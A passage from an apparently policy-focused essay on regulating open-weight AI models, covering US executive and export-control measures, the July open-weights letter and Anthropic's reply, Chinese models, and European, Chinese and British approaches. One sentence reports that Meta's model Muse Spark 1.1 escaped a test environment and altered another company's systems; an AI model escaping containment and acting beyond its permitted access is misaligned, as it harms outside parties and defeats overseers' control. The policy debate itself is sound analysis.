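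These measures don't depend on which model an attacker has, and a clearinghouse can spare maintainers from receiving the same report from several companies. But somebody at the hospital still has to install the patch, and an executive order cannot appropriate money for that work. The order only asks officials to look for existing grant funds, which would only pay for finding flaws.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

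In July, reports that some officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models alarmed companies that use or support open weights. On 24 July they published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which compares open models with the open-source software behind most of the internet. The letter had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI, which signed late.

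CBS News reports that the signatories accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed prohibiting them. Their best argument is that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to find flaws and rehearse their response. They also warn that relying only on closed models isn't inherently safe, since someone can steal or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. Hugging Face's use of open models to investigate its own break-in supports the argument about defence.

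The argument is weaker where defenders cannot act as fast as attackers. On 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that a capable model might let someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Giving both sides the same model would then favour the attacker. Amodei also doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

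Amodei argued against banning American businesses from using Chinese models. He said a ban would do nothing about misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed tighter controls on chips sold to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

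Both sides reject a blanket ban on open weights, so they agree more than the public argument suggested. They differ over what should happen to a model that fails a test. Compulsory testing has little effect unless the developer must fix or withhold a model that fails. The developer of a closed model might satisfy the tester by adding filters. An open model with the same capability may have no adequate fix, so a test that applies the same standard to both could block more open releases than closed ones.

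That may be the right result if the danger is real, but it would also benefit companies that sell closed models. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) treats Anthropic's cybersecurity worries as credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. The letter's supporters have commercial interests too, since NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on and cloud companies rent those chips out. These motives don't make either side's argument wrong, but they are a reason to prefer tests by someone outside the industry.

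### Should government reviews include open weights?

On 4 August, the White House showed leading AI companies its framework for the voluntary reviews. The framework excluded American open-weight models, although later advances could bring them in, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so its reasons for the exclusion are not on record. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by NVIDIA and a new group called the Little Tech Association. MacCarthy understands the exclusion to cover Chinese open models as well.

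NTIA's reasoning is a better defence of the exclusion than lobbying. If closed models gain dangerous abilities first, testing them gives the government warning of what open models will soon be able to do, and small developers avoid the cost of a review. Testing refusals is also less useful when users can remove them.

This defence depends on open models being behind in every dangerous area. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, compared with 83.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lead is tiny and comes from Z.ai's own tests, but it shows that an open model can match closed ones at one step of an attack while trailing badly at another. Testing only closed models could miss this.

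MacCarthy argues for including open-weight models in testing because the risk to the public does not depend on a developer's business model. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy finds it absurd that this plan should exempt the new model from tests that the old one would face.

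His case for review before release is stronger than he suggests, because a developer cannot correct a missed problem after releasing the weights. The tests would have to cover altered versions of the model, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss.

MacCarthy also wants to ban models that fail. He argues that the government can enforce a ban through the sites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies that run large models, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He points out that bans on guns and child abuse images do not stop every offender, but governments still consider them worthwhile.

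The comparison with guns is limited because a model, unlike a gun, can be copied for free. A ban would work best against very large models that most attackers can run only on rented computers, and it would mostly stop opportunists. It would do little against a foreign group with its own hardware.

### Where export controls can work

Export controls are the strongest tool the American government has used on AI models so far, and it applied them to two closed models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government removed the controls on Fable around the start of July, according to *Anthropic's Fable model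 is back* (Kahn, 2026).

The episode shows how much control a government has over a closed model, and how indiscriminate that control can be. Legitimate American customers lost access along with everyone else. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the same order could have slowed new downloads from American sites but could not have affected existing copies.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is the supply of chips, because developers need them to train a model before they can publish its weights. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that on 16 November the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers, to stop Chinese companies from training models on computers abroad that they could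 not legally import.

Unlike a rule about publishing weights, chip controls affect companies outside American jurisdiction. Amodei expects them to help prevent misuse indirectly by making it harder for those companies to train dangerous models. But the controls slow Chinese AI in general, including models that would never be dangerous, and they don't affect weights that are already public or that American companies publish.

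The controls' value against misuse therefore depends on how defenders use the extra time. If the controls made open models trail closed ones by five months instead of three, hospitals that install patches within a month would be better protected against flaws that closed models had found, but hospitals that never install patches would only be attacked later.

### Chinese models and American customers

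By the autumn, the debate in Washington was mostly about dependence on China, a problem that calls for different measures than misuse does. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November congressional report on American companies that use Chinese open models. In August, open-weight models received 60 percent of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and most of those models were Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

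Uren thinks the report is vague about specific security risks but praises its recommendation that the United States build up its own open models. A good American model would reduce dependence on foreign ones, but criminals could download it too, so it would reduce misuse only if its developers tested and filtered it better than their competitors do.

Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported in November that officials were discussing a rule to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The rule would aim to discourage use of these models without new restrictions. Officials had not taken punitive action against Chinese AI companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes officials as preferring bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation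 and support for domestic competition.

None of these measures targets attackers. A disclosure rule might persuade Airbnb to change supplier, but a ransomware group will not disclose which model it uses. The measures could even harm defenders if they discouraged hospitals or security firms from running a capable model on their own systems.

### Europe, China and Britain

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

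The law therefore places duties mainly on the developer, and some of them suit open models poorly. A developer can test a model before release, but can report an incident only if someone tells it about one. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps of this kind in the Act and its accompanying code of practice. Özcan and colleagues similarly consider current governance in general poorly equipped for models that cannot be recalled.

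The Chinese standards body TC260 has recommended that developers work more closely with open-source communities. According to Tse and colleagues, it advises clearer rules on disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security obligations. Disclosure could help a hosting site decide whether to accept a model. A list of prohibited uses could give the site grounds for removing a version tailored to crime, though it does little to stop someone who already intends to commit one.

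Britain has focused on regulating how AI is used. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked how the government could delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI considered a serious risk for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that AI should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Regulating use avoids burdening legitimate users and suits harms that existing law covers, such as fraud.

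Intervening at the point of use is hard with a private copy of an open model, because it may run on a computer that nobody else can see. RUSI therefore wants the government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply, and to build up guidance, technical skills and relationships before serious criminals routinely use capable open models. The best reason to do this early is that police need to know what they may demand from a hosting company before they have an urgent case. Clearer powers would also protect legitimate users if Parliament limited when police could examine what people ask a model.

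Clarifying these powers costs little compared with most other measures, and the government can do it alone. It would mainly help police investigate crimes and deter people who fear being caught. It would not replace earlier measures against biological weapons.

### Who pays and who benefits

Many decisions stop short of restricting weights partly because the organisations able to act often pay for a measure while others receive most of the benefit.

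| Who can act | Measure | Main cost | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test longer or withhold weights | Lost customers and delay | Possible victims anywhere |
| Hosting site | Refuse dangerous or tailored models | Staff time and lost users | People depicted or attacked |
| DNA supplier | Screen orders and customers | Slower, more expensive sales | The public |
| Company running an open model | Add filters and monitoring | Staff and software | The company and its customers |
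| Hospital | Install patches quickly | Interrupted services | The hospital and its patients |

Suppose a developer could prevent $30 million of harm to strangers by spending $5 million on further testing and repairs. This is worthwhile for society, but the developer gets nothing back. If courts made it pay for a tenth of the harm, the work would save it $3 million, which is still less than the cost. It would have a financial reason to act only if it had to pay for more than a sixth of the harm.

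Making developers liable for misuse is difficult because an attacker may alter the model and leave no record of which model they used. Liability could also deter universities and small companies from publishing harmless models. Requiring developers to run specified tests on the most capable models would be easier to enforce, since inspectors could check compliance before any harm occurred.

Hospitals, by contrast, would benefit from patching but may lack the staff or money to do it. Spending public money there may prevent more harm than a new rule would, which is a good argument for the help the June order promises to small institutions.

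Open weights also move some security work from developers to their users. In a joint paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn organisations that they may have to supply the filters and monitoring that a closed model's developer would normally provide, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They also recommend checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that nobody has tampered with the files. It is reasonable to give organisations this work, since they know best how they will use the model. But these precautions mostly protect the organisation itself, and nobody takes them for the people whom an attacker might target with another copy.

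### When another country publishes the same capability

Countries face similar incentives. Suppose a government stops its companies from publishing a model that would cause $10 million of harm a month worldwide, and a foreign company publishes an equivalent three months later. The restriction prevents $30 million of harm. If a third of that harm would have occurred in the country that imposed the restriction, that country gains $10 million but bears the whole cost in lost business. The country gains nothing if an equivalent model is already available.

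This is the best argument against acting alone, but it is much weaker when only one or two companies could release the capability soon. A three-month delay can be valuable if defenders have fixes ready to install, and a biological weapon could do so much harm that even a short delay justifies large sacrifices.

Both Amodei and MacCarthy conclude that effective controls need China's cooperation. MacCarthy would make access to the American market conditional on passing safety tests. That could give foreign developers that want American customers a reason to take part, but it would have less influence on a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money elsewhere.

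An agreement on biology seems more likely than one on hacking. A pandemic would harm China as much as anyone, and developers can filter out dangerous biology with less disruption to their customers than if they filtered out hacking skills, which governments also want for their own spies. Z.ai's two-week delay is some evidence that a Chinese developer will accept a small setback for safety, but the company still published a model deliberately trained to find flaws.
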